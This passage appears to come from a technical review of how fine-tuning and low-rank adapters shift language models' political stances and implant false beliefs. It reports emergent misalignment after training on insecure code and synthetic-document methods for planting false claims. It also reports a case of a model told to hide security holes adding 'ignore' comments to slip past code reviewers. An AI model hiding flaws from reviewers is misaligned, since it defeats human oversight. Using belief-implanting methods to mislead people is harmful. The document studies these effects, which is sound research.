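Training on answers about musical taste had almost as much effect as training on answers about economics. Across the same ten categories, the average shift was −0.22 for the version that prefers country music and +0.15 for the version that prefers hip-hop, pop and indie. Terry's two versions did not diverge like this, perhaps because musical taste is a better indicator of an American's politics than a favorite team is. The effect also depends on the kind of taste. A version trained to be a classical music snob moved right on personal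 relationships but left on the environment, and its average shift was only −0.03.

With the business and finance answers, the averages were −0.14 and +0.13. Training on the 50 answers about workplace policy moved the model left by 0.15. Those answers advise managers to treat using a colleague's pronouns as a baseline expectation and argue against a full return to the office. A reader could guess the writer's politics from a few of them, so it is not very surprising that training on them moves the model's other opinions.

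One version of the food safety data gives accurate advice in the tone of a wellness magazine. Training on it moved answers about health by 0.48 on a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). Answers about hobbies and games moved too, by 0.27, which suggests that the judge was partly scoring tone.

A more direct test used 40 prompts in which users describe delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. The judge scored how firmly the model pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74 and the wellness version 0.58. The version trained on right-leaning business advice scored 0.51, although its data had nothing to do with health, so the drop is not specific to the wellness tone.

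### Five examples in the prompt

On new economics questions, putting five right-leaning or five left-leaning examples in the prompt produced most of the intended change. The right-leaning examples moved the model by −0.21, compared with −0.26 after training, and the left-leaning examples moved it by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On the ten other subjects, the left-leaning examples still had most of the effect of training, with an average shift of +0.15. The right-leaning examples had almost no effect there, averaging −0.01, so nearly all of the amplification was on the right.

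Graham and colleagues recommend this kind of prompt as an easy way to preview which direction training will move a model. The preview worked well for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, it was slightly in the wrong direction on criminal justice, the topic where training then produced its largest shift.

The comparison is also uneven, because the prompt contained 5 examples while training used 200, four times each. All 200 answers come to about 30,000 words, which would have fit in a single GPT-4.1 prompt. Without testing that longer prompt, it is hard to know how much of the amplification comes from training and how much from the number of examples.

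### Extreme answers

Some versions also gave extreme answers that nobody had asked for. Graham and colleagues asked each version eight open questions, 20 times each, mostly about its views on a group such as immigrants or Jewish people. The original GPT-4.1 gave no extreme answers. The version trained on right-leaning economics gave them 28% of the time, and the version trained on the country-music answers gave them 51% of the time. These answers included claims that inherited differences explain racial inequality, and hostile generalizations about the group in question. Because there were only eight questions, the confidence interval for the 28% is wide, from 7% to 48%.

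The left-leaning economics version had a rate of 1%, but the questions mostly concern groups that right-wing extremists attack, so they are a poor test of left-wing extremism. On 85 prompts written to elicit extreme left-wing views, it scored 0.37 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for the original. Some of its answers were sympathetic to political violence.

The right-trained version scored 0.31 on the same left-wing prompts. If training had only shifted the model's answers to the right, it should not have become more likely to defend communist revolution. Part of the increase is probably a general loss of resistance to leading prompts, which earlier researchers found after many kinds of fine-tuning. The balanced version's results are consistent with this. It scored 0.28 on prompts for extreme right-wing views, as high as the right-trained version, but gave no extreme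 answers to the open questions.

A standard ability test would not have revealed any of this. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, every version scored within 1 point of the original except one trained on false claims about food, which lost 16 points.

### The same data in a low-rank adapter

Graham and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters for Gemma 3 12B, with an α of 128 and eight passes over the training data. The judge gave the original model a score of 0.58, and 38.6% of the options that model chose were left-wing. The next table shows how the adapters changed both figures.

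| Training data | Change in judge's score | Change in left-wing choices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | −0.04 | −17.9 |
| Economics, left-leaning | +0.09 | +6.9 |
| Economics, balanced | −0.06 | −6.5 |
| Music, country | −0.04 | −26.4 |
| Music, hip-hop and pop | +0.02 | +15.0 |
| Workplace policy | +0.05 | +7.4 |

The judge's scores moved in the same directions as for GPT-4.1, but by much less. The averages include two extra categories, one of them a control. Over the ten categories in the earlier table, the right-leaning economics adapter moved Gemma's average score by about −0.05, and the left-leaning one moved it by about +0.11.

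Spillover was also less even. The right-leaning economics adapter moved answers on criminal justice by −0.11 and on education by −0.12, but no other category by more than 0.05. The left-leaning adapter moved all ten categories by between 0.07 and 0.14. The country-music adapter moved Gemma right on cultural taste and education but left on non-Western politics and criminal justice.

According to the judge's scores, balanced data moved Gemma further right than right-leaning data did. Both versions scored above the midpoint, at 0.52 and 0.54, so this again looks like a move towards the middle. In the forced choices, the right-leaning adapter had by far the larger effect, so a developer who used only one of the two tests would rank the adapters differently depending on which test it was.

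The researchers also tried a lower rank and fewer passes.

| Adapter | Right-leaning data, judge | Left-leaning data, judge | Right-leaning data, choices (points) | Left-leaning data, choices (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, 8 passes | −0.020 | +0.060 | −12.7 | +4.3 |
| Rank 64, 4 passes | −0.035 | +0.073 | −12.4 | +5.8 |
| Rank 64, 8 passes | −0.039 | +0.087 | −17.9 | +6.9 |

Higher rank and longer training both increased spillover, but each row comes from a single run. The −0.039 estimate has a confidence interval of −0.056 to −0.021, which barely excludes the rank-32 result.

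The smaller shifts on Gemma don't show that adapters limit spillover, because the models and their training also differed greatly. GPT-4.1's weights were updated after every example, for about 800 updates on the economics data. Gemma's were updated after every 16 examples, for about 100 updates. A fair comparison would train Gemma on the same schedule, once with an adapter and once with full fine-tuning.

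### Why a broad change is easier to learn

In *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code and found that the models gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and even rank-1 adapters can produce it. When Graham and colleagues put examples of insecure code in a prompt instead of training on them, the broad misalignment did not appear.

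Harmless training data can also shift a model's views. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), researchers trained a model to use bird names that were current only in the 19th century. It then behaved as if it were in that century, giving the number of US states as 38. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for food, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Both models seem to have learned what kind of speaker would give the answers they were trained on.

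Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that the broad change is simply the easier solution for a model to learn. A toy example makes this plausible. Suppose a model represents each question by two numbers. The first is 1 if the question is about economics, and the second is 1 if it asks for an opinion. An opinion question about economics is (1, 1) and one about crime is (0, 1). An adapter with weights a₁ and a₂ moves the answer to the right by

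$$\text{shift} = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2$$

The training data contain only economics questions and require a shift of 2. Many pairs of weights provide it, including these three:

| Weights (a₁, a₂) | Shift on economics | Shift on crime | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

All three fit the data perfectly, but only the first is confined to economics. Ordinary training from zero arrives at (1, 1), which is also the smallest change that fits the data. It raises both weights equally because both numbers are 1 in every example. The resulting shift on crime is half as large as the shift on economics, although no example mentioned crime. The model doesn't learn the narrow solution because nothing in the data trains it to treat other opinion questions differently.

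If this explanation is right, spillover should be weaker for questions that have less in common with the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports this pattern after training on liberal and conservative conversations. The ideological shifts shrank as the questions became more distant in meaning from the training data, but the training still changed results on a separate test of gender bias.

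Broad changes may also be less stable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with adapters but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A handful of well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. After equalizing the lengths, the experimenters could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

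### Mixing in unrelated data

One proposed remedy is to dilute the slanted data. Graham and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the 200 slanted economics answers and 200 ordinary assistant answers about programming, productivity and practical tasks. For the left-leaning version, this halved the average shift on unrelated subjects to +0.10, but the shifts remained significant in all ten categories. For the right-leaning version, the average fell to −0.02, and only the shifts on the environment (−0.10) and science (−0.04) remained significant.

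The result for science is borderline, with an interval from −0.09 to just below zero. Ten independent tests of this kind have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the right-leaning version may have had only one real residual shift.

Graham and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sides to GPT-4.1's original left lean, which right-leaning training has to overcome. Tone may also matter. When they rewrote the economics answers in the usual chatbot style, the average shift fell from −0.20 to −0.13 for right-leaning data but only from +0.19 to +0.16 for left-leaning data. The rate of extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28% to 2% for the right-leaning version. The model may associate right-wing views more with the academic voice than with the chatbot voice. If so, 200 ordinary chatbot answers would weaken the right-leaning version more than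 the left-leaning one.

The researchers also tested the mixed versions on prompts for extreme right-wing views, but they report no results for new economics questions, so it isn't clear whether the models kept the intended slant on economics. If mixing weakened that slant too, it would have reduced the overall effect of the training rather than confining it to economics.

The toy example suggests that adding examples that hold the model's original position on other contested topics should work better than adding generic data. A programming question that asks for no opinion is (0, 0), so it affects neither weight. A question about crime with a neutral answer is (0, 1) with a required shift of 0, which forces a₂ to zero and leaves the narrow solution (2, 0). In a real model, programming answers share some features with political ones, which may be why generic data helped at all. Graham and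 colleagues tested only the generic mixture.

### Political neurons

A developer could also try to block the broad change inside the network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that carry a model's political stance. A neuron here is one of the numbers computed in the layers that process each token separately. The figures below come from a 2025 version of the study, which covers four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights and does not mention adapters.

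The researchers used Chen and colleagues' data set, which has about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For every topic they trained a left and a right version of the model. They then ran both versions on the same text of T tokens and measured how differently each neuron i responded:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(t) - a_i^{\text{left}}(t)\right)^2}$$

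Here a is the neuron's activation on token t. For each topic, the researchers listed the roughly 5% of neurons with the highest scores. Neurons on all six lists are "general political neurons", and the other listed neurons are topic-specific. The general ones made up 4.35% of all neurons and the topic-specific ones 0.65%, so the lists were nearly identical.

To test what these neurons do, Zhang and colleagues copied their activations from a right-trained model into the original model while it was answering. Copying the general neurons shifted the original model's answers to the right on all topics, while copying the neurons for one topic mainly shifted its answers on that topic. This is good evidence that the general neurons affect political answers, but not that they are specifically political. The study did not compare models that differ in something else, such as formality, and the same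 neurons might stand out in that comparison too.

The remedy, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons' output weights during training and lets the rest of the model learn. Stance runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). When the model is trained on topic j, spillover is the typical change on the other five topics:

$$R_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(S_i^{\text{trained}} - S_i^{\text{original}}\right)^2}$$

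In this formula S is the stance on a topic, not a neuron's score. The table gives averages over the six training topics.

| Model | Spillover, ordinary training | Spillover, general neurons frozen | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 38% |

Zhang and colleagues report a reduction of about 20%. For three of the four models, that figure matches the drop in points on the stance scale, so the relative reduction is larger than they claim, but at least 60% of the spillover remains. The benefit varies by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, freezing halved the spillover from training on crime (0.85 to 0.43) but hardly changed the spillover from training on science (0.55 to 0.51). Freezing the same number of random neurons did not help that model.

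The study does not test this, but a developer could adapt the method to a low-rank adapter by keeping the chosen neurons' rows of B, or columns of A, at zero. The matching rows or columns of BA would then be zero too.

One of its results is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Loosening the threshold only adds neurons to the frozen set, so spillover should stay low. Instead, for Llama 3.1 8B, average spillover rose from 0.42 at a 5% threshold to 0.58 at 25%, close to the 0.63 of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the looser threshold separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the original general neurons were still frozen, so the model must have learned much of the broad shift through other weights.

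## Whether training changes what a model believes or only what it says

After political training, a model might say that rent caps don't reduce building but still assume that they do when it forecasts a city's housing supply. The training would then have changed the model's stated position but not a belief it uses in reasoning. Rent caps are a poor subject for testing this because experts disagree about their effects. Researchers have mostly trained models on false claims about plain facts instead, then looked for situations where the old knowledge comes back.

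In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. *How Can You Tell If You've Instilled a False Belief*, which replicates some of their results, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. If so, an experiment's result depends heavily on which tendencies it measures.

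### Writing a false claim into thousands of documents

Wang and colleagues use a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They present the false claim in ordinary text, because a model gets most of its knowledge from such text. They first describe, in some detail, a world in which the claim is true. One of their claims is that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then plans and writes specific documents of each kind, and revises them to fit the description. Finally, the researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, as if they were web pages.

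Wang and colleagues mainly used Claude 3.5 Haiku and don't specify whether they trained it with an adapter. For two open models with 70 billion weights, they mostly used adapters with rank 64 and an α of 128. Full fine-tuning did better than an adapter on the least plausible claims.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a separate rank-64 adapter for each false claim in its main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each adapter on 40,000 invented documents of about 500 tokens each (20 million tokens in all), mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A rank-1 adapter did much worse after one pass through the data but worked well after ten.

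Less text can be enough if the model only has to repeat the claim. *Propensities Please* (2026) typically trained rank-32 adapters on two million tokens, and its models' accuracy on open questions about the new facts rose from 0% to more than 80%. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims usually began to take hold after 1 to 5 million tokens, and that further documents helped most with the least plausible claims.

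This training can also make a model bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. In one example, the model mentioned Relyvrio to a user who only wanted advice on a career in healthcare policy. Such mentions became less common when the training data also included web pages. They also became less common when every invented document started with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to produce, so that it learned to associate the subject with the tag. Even with these changes, the models mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

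### One claim and three questions

A model that has only learned to repeat a claim will do well on questions that resemble the training documents. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked about the claim's consequences without mentioning the claim, to test whether it also affects the model's other answers. The table shows three questions based on their cake example, each further from the training text than the last. The answers illustrate what to expect and are not quotations from a model.

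| Question | If the model uses the claim in its reasoning | If it has only learned the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What temperature should I bake a cake at? | 450°F | 450°F |
| What heat precautions does a commercial bakery need? | Precautions for ovens running at 450°F | Precautions for ovens running at 350°F |
| What does a bakery spend each year on maintaining equipment? | A higher estimate, because hotter ovens wear out sooner | An ordinary estimate |

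The first question can't distinguish the two cases. In the second, the model has to supply the temperature itself, which would already reveal a shallow change. In the third, it has to reason from temperature to wear, then to repairs and replacements, and finally to a budget. At any of these steps, the model could revert to what it knew before. Slocum and colleagues also set practical tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven.

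The researchers compared the adapters with two other methods, prompting and direct editing, on 24 false claims. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a single layer so that a given subject (the best temperature for baking a cake) leads to a new answer (450°F). AlphaEdit also restricts the change so that it disturbs other knowledge as little as possible.

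An LLM judge then decided whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth. Both the adapters and the prompts did well. Except on the least plausible claims, the models consistently used the false information in practical tasks, and it also affected their estimates. An adapter trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance even changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

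AlphaEdit mostly failed when Slocum and colleagues used it to implant a story of several paragraphs. It was designed to replace one short fact with another, so they had to break the story into such replacements. Their result therefore shows that AlphaEdit can't easily implant a whole account, but it may still work for a single fact.

When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A developer who tested only direct questions would not notice the difference.

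### Challenges and longer thinking

Prompted and trained models answered indirect questions similarly but responded differently when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the claim, much as prompted characters drop their role when a user tells them to. Most of the trained models kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from the invented documents.

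A control experiment shows why such tests are necessary. When the researchers told an untrained model to pretend the claim was true, it scored well on direct questions. Its score fell sharply once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning.

Slocum and colleagues let Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but the extra thinking did not consistently weaken any of six implanted claims. Qwen once noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. Models changed their position during reasoning at most about 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that reasoning training doesn't currently reward models for questioning their own factual beliefs, so a model trained to question them might recover the truth more often.

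How well a claim survived depended mainly on how plausible it was initially. The next table summarizes the results in words, since most of them appear only in charts. Its last column gives the results of a test of the model's internal activations.

| Type of false claim | Example | Used in practical tasks | Kept under challenge | Separable from true facts inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Yes | Yes | No |
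| Event covered by the training data | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | Yes | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly | In most cases |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less consistently | Often not | Yes |

The results for the most recent events are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose surprising real events and the original model often already gave the false version a higher probability. Across all 24 claims, the probability the original model gave the false answer on multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

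A model can use a claim that it also rejects, as happened with the gravity claim. Both research teams found that the trained model solved physics problems with the cube law, but when Wang and colleagues showed Haiku the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was right, it chose the ordinary square law. They found the same pattern with the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment. Haiku judged this false when asked to consider it, but a version instructed to hide security holes in code sometimes added such comments. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so that result doesn't depend on training.

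For plausible claims, Wang and colleagues found that prompting worked at least as well as training on their tests, which involved less sustained pressure than the debates. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompting and training. It trains a model on documents that each follow a list of the facts they assume, so that the model learns to accept whatever such a list contains. This works better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gives way when a user keeps arguing. Models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim hold up better.

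### Looking for the claim inside the model

A model could learn to act as if a claim were true while its activations still marked the claim as false. To check for this, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. If h is the vector of activations at the end of a statement, the probe computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and w and b are fitted to statements already known to be true or false. The vector w is a direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds. Slocum and colleagues fitted it on 200 simple statements about whether, for example, a named airline is a company. They then applied it to each false claim and to the truth the claim was meant to replace.

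For most claims, the probe classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false in trained models. It did the same in prompted models, which often gave up the claim when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of a lasting change. Prompted models' scores also fell further than trained models' scores when the system prompt warned that the model had learned something false.

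In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 true or false facts that they had not implanted. They trained a new probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. This time the training data included implanted falsehoods, so the probe could detect whatever they have in common. It identified most of them but missed all the claims about the most recent events and three of the five about earlier events.

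The model may believe a claim even if the probe catches it. The invented documents contain many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to rely partly on how normal or surprising a statement is. The true implanted facts were meant to rule out such clues but may not have removed them all.

### What carries over to contested questions

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts. They say their work does not cover connected systems of belief or beliefs about values, so most conclusions drawn from it about political adapters are inference.

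A stance on a contested issue usually combines several factual beliefs with a judgment about their importance. Whether a city should cap rents depends on how much less developers would build, which tenants would benefit, and how much those tenants' security matters compared with cheaper homes for others later. Training on documents could in principle give a model beliefs about the first two, but the third is a question of values. Similarly, a model that accepts the Kansas claim has a false belief about a vote on abortion, but that belief doesn't determine whether the model supports abortion rights.

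Changing one belief may not change the others that depend on it. For example, a model trained on the claim that astronomers found a new planet in 2025 should also expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test whether such related beliefs change. In a model with 3 billion weights, they consistently did, but unrelated beliefs changed too. In a model with 8 billion weights, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones didn't always change much. With only two models, it's hard to know whether size explains the difference. Either result would be a problem for a stance that rests on many linked beliefs.

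The three-question test also works less well for stances. Anyone who thinks cakes need 450°F has to expect bakery ovens to be hot, so an estimate based on 350°F shows that the change is shallow. A supporter of rent caps can expect them to reduce building a lot or hardly at all. If an adapter that favors caps also lowers the model's estimate of lost construction, the change has gone deeper, but the model is now adjusting its factual estimates to suit its position. A better test would be to give the model a fixed set of facts about a city, ask for a housing plan without mentioning rent caps, and see whether the plan includes them.

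*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closest to such a test. The researchers trained models on political conversations, which affected a separate task measuring gender bias. They also trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. These documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions about the subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behavior in practical tasks. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts.

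The comparison isn't quite even, because the two kinds of training covered different subjects and researchers tested them on different tasks. But training on documents had a negative result here, while Slocum and colleagues succeeded with it on practical tasks, and the difference in subject may explain why. Code for a smart oven needs a temperature, so the implanted fact has an obvious use. A model planning a week's menu doesn't need a fact about factory farms unless it also gives weight to animal welfare.

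Another possibility is that the models had learned the information but the tasks did not prompt them to recall it. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* describes this as one of the biggest hurdles with the method. Models recalled the implanted information when asked directly, but it often did not appear in their reasoning during a test.

Training on survey answers can change a model even more narrowly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a model trained to match the distribution of people's choices among lettered options. Training on one topic brought the model's choices closer to people's on nearly every other topic tested, but its free-form answers showed no discernible difference from the original model's. This comparison relied on reading samples, which could miss a small shift. Still, the result suggests that adapters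 trained only to choose options, such as those of Suh and colleagues, may match people better on questionnaires without affecting what the model writes.

How the training data is framed may also determine whether a model adopts a stance as its own. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in only the least plausible claims. They also trained on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend the claim was true. When they removed that prompt for testing, the model no longer believed any of the claims. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

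If stances work the same way, an adapter trained on examples that name a party, like Stammbach and colleagues' Swiss adapter, should mostly learn what that party would say. The model might answer much as before when the prompt doesn't name a party. That would suit a developer who wants to represent several parties faithfully. *PoliTune*'s examples name no role, so its adapters are more likely to change the answers the model gives when it isn't asked to play one.

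However, *PoliTune*'s adapters may not have changed what the models believe. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 varied documents to implant one claim, while each *PoliTune* adapter trained with DPO learned from fewer than 3,000 pairs covering all of politics. Those pairs contain little text about any single factual question, so they are unlikely to replace what a model has already learned about it, although nobody has run the indirect tests on a political adapter.

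## Whether low rank is what limits steering

An adapter that fails to shift a model's answers on some topics may be too small. At rank 16, for example, it might have enough capacity to move the model toward the political right in general but not to learn a separate position on each of fifty questions. If so, raising the rank or training all the weights would fix the problem. But the cause could instead be training data that contains nothing on those topics, or a base model that lacks the relevant knowledge or leans strongly the other way. In that case, a larger adapter would fail on the same topics.

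Experimenters can tell these explanations apart only by varying the rank and keeping everything else fixed. Most of the political studies report results for only one rank, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on traits, facts and exam questions.

### Opposite shifts along one line

A rank-1 adapter might seem able only to push every answer the same way, but the arithmetic allows more than that. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. Leaving out the scaling factor, the adapter changes a matrix's output by

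$$\Delta h = b\,(a \cdot x)$$

Here a · x is a single number that depends on the input x. It can be large, small or negative, so the input determines how far the output moves along the line through b and in which direction.

Suppose the output is two numbers, the first for how far right an answer leans (negative means left) and the second for how heavily it qualifies its claims. The input is (1, 0) for a question about rent caps and (0, 1) for a question about tariffs. A developer wants the model to move right on rent caps and left on tariffs. This combination would suit a populist conservative, because the Political Compass counts support for protectionism as left-wing. With a = (1, −1) and b = (2, 0), the output shifts by (2, 0) on rent caps and by (−2, 0) on tariffs, so a single direction is enough to produce opposite shifts on the two topics.

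The next table adds a third topic, carbon taxes, and a third number to the input.

| Topic | Input | A pattern that rank 1 can produce | A pattern that needs rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent caps | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Tariffs | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Carbon taxes | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

Moving right on carbon taxes as well only requires a = (1, −1, 1), so the rank stays at 1. But if the model should keep its side on carbon taxes and qualify its claims more, the shift is (0, 2), which isn't on the line through (2, 0). The adapter then needs a second column and row:

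$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, rank limits the number of different kinds of change, not the number of topics. A mix of left and right answers, like the one Kabir and colleagues found after right-wing training, is therefore not evidence that the rank was too low. Low rank is a more plausible problem on complex topics, where the model may need to change sides, add qualifications and use evidence better, all in the same answer.

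The example understates the difficulty because it gives every topic its own input number, while real topics overlap. If the inputs were (1, 0.9) for rent caps and (0.9, 1) for tariffs, a would have to be ten times as large as before, (10, −10), to produce the same opposite shifts. A higher rank wouldn't help, because the model represents the two topics almost identically. Training tends to find small changes that fit the data, so it is more likely to move both topics the same way unless the data clearly separate them.

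In another respect, the example is too strict because it has only one matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has seven main weight matrices in each of its 32 layers, so a rank-1 adapter on all of them has 224 separate pairs of a and b.

Work on activation steering suggests that separating neighboring political topics can require more than one direction. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents a concept as a set of directions instead of a single vector. Its method isolated a signal specific to abortion by removing the part related to LGBTQ issues from a shared set of directions for social values. Steering with one concept at a time could not isolate that signal. This result applies only loosely to adapters, because a steering vector adds the same shift to every input, while the shift from even a rank-1 adapter varies with the input.

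### How little rank a trait needs

When Baines and colleagues lowered the rank of the personality adapters in *Persona Cartography* from 64, the adapters still changed the traits strongly, even at rank 1. Rank-1 adapters can also produce emergent misalignment, so a broad change in behavior doesn't need a high rank.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, went further and asked whether an adapter's effect needs to depend on the input at all. If ΔW is the adapter's weight change and μ is the average input, then

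$$\Delta W x = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (x - \mu)$$

ΔWμ is the same for every input, and the remaining term varies. The researchers trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. They used nine behaviors and 17 tasks with known answers, such as exam questions and text classification. Four of the behaviors were traits, such as answering in a given language, persona or format. Three were transformations, such as returning the last word of the input. The other two were arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table, which the model could learn only from the training data.

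They then ran each adapter with only one of the two terms. The table shows how much of its original gain remained.

| Type of training | Constant term only | Constant term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with known answers | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary rules | 74% | 26% |

Except for the arbitrary rules, the two columns add up to more than 100%, because either term alone can often produce the right answer. The 61% depends on how the researchers removed the constant term, and two other methods left 75% and 84%.

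Gröger and colleagues next replaced the adapter with a single trained vector per layer, added to every input. Average accuracy on the tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for a rank-8 adapter and 62.0% for the original models. Raising an adapter's rank from 1 to 64 changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, even though it increased the number of trained weights from 1.2 million to 74 million in a model with 1.5 billion weights. They conclude that the base model already has the abilities and that training mostly puts it into the state where it uses them.

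It is less clear that a constant push would be enough for political stances. In the example with rent caps and tariffs, the shifts cancel out if the two topics are equally common, so the constant term is zero and the whole effect depends on the input. A constant push could still work if it moved the model towards representing a conservative speaker and later layers turned that into the matching stance on each topic. But such a push would probably produce a stereotypical set of views, rather than those of, say, a liberal who supports military spending. Gröger and colleagues did not test contested topics.

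### Adapters against full fine-tuning

If low rank were a serious limit, full fine-tuning should clearly do better than adapters. Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, using one data set of general instructions and one of reasoning problems. The researchers searched for the best learning rate for each setting. Adapters needed a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same rate would be unfair to one of them.

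Early in training, the learning curves were nearly identical at every rank. High-rank adapters continued to match full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, but they kept improving at a slower pace and did not reach a fixed limit. In reinforcement learning on math problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

Slocum and colleagues' results on false claims fit this pattern. Their rank-1 adapter did much worse than higher-rank adapters after one pass through the documents but worked well after ten. Wang and colleagues' results are some evidence against it, since full fine-tuning did better than an adapter on the least plausible claims. Some changes may therefore be hard enough that adapter size matters, although more training might have closed the gap there too.

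In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning. They trained four models with 3 to 7 billion weights towards simple preferences, such as a favorite animal, and towards what they call complex biases. These are whole claims, such as "AI is superior to humans" or a statement that Barack Obama runs Apple. Both kinds carried over with either method. For the complex biases, the evidence is that the target phrase became more probable, but its probability usually remained low, so the models rarely stated these claims outright. The claims are also complex only in having several words, so they don't test whether a model can handle a question with several sides.

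Nief and colleagues reported that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, Feng later found the effect at every rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data for each. An apparent difference between ranks can therefore come from poor tuning.

Which layers are adapted can matter more than rank. In Thinking Machines' tests, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the layers that process each token separately. Suh and colleagues adapted only attention matrices when they predicted survey answers. That choice could explain part of their remaining error, such as the weak improvement on questions about guns.

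### The capacity of an adapter in bits

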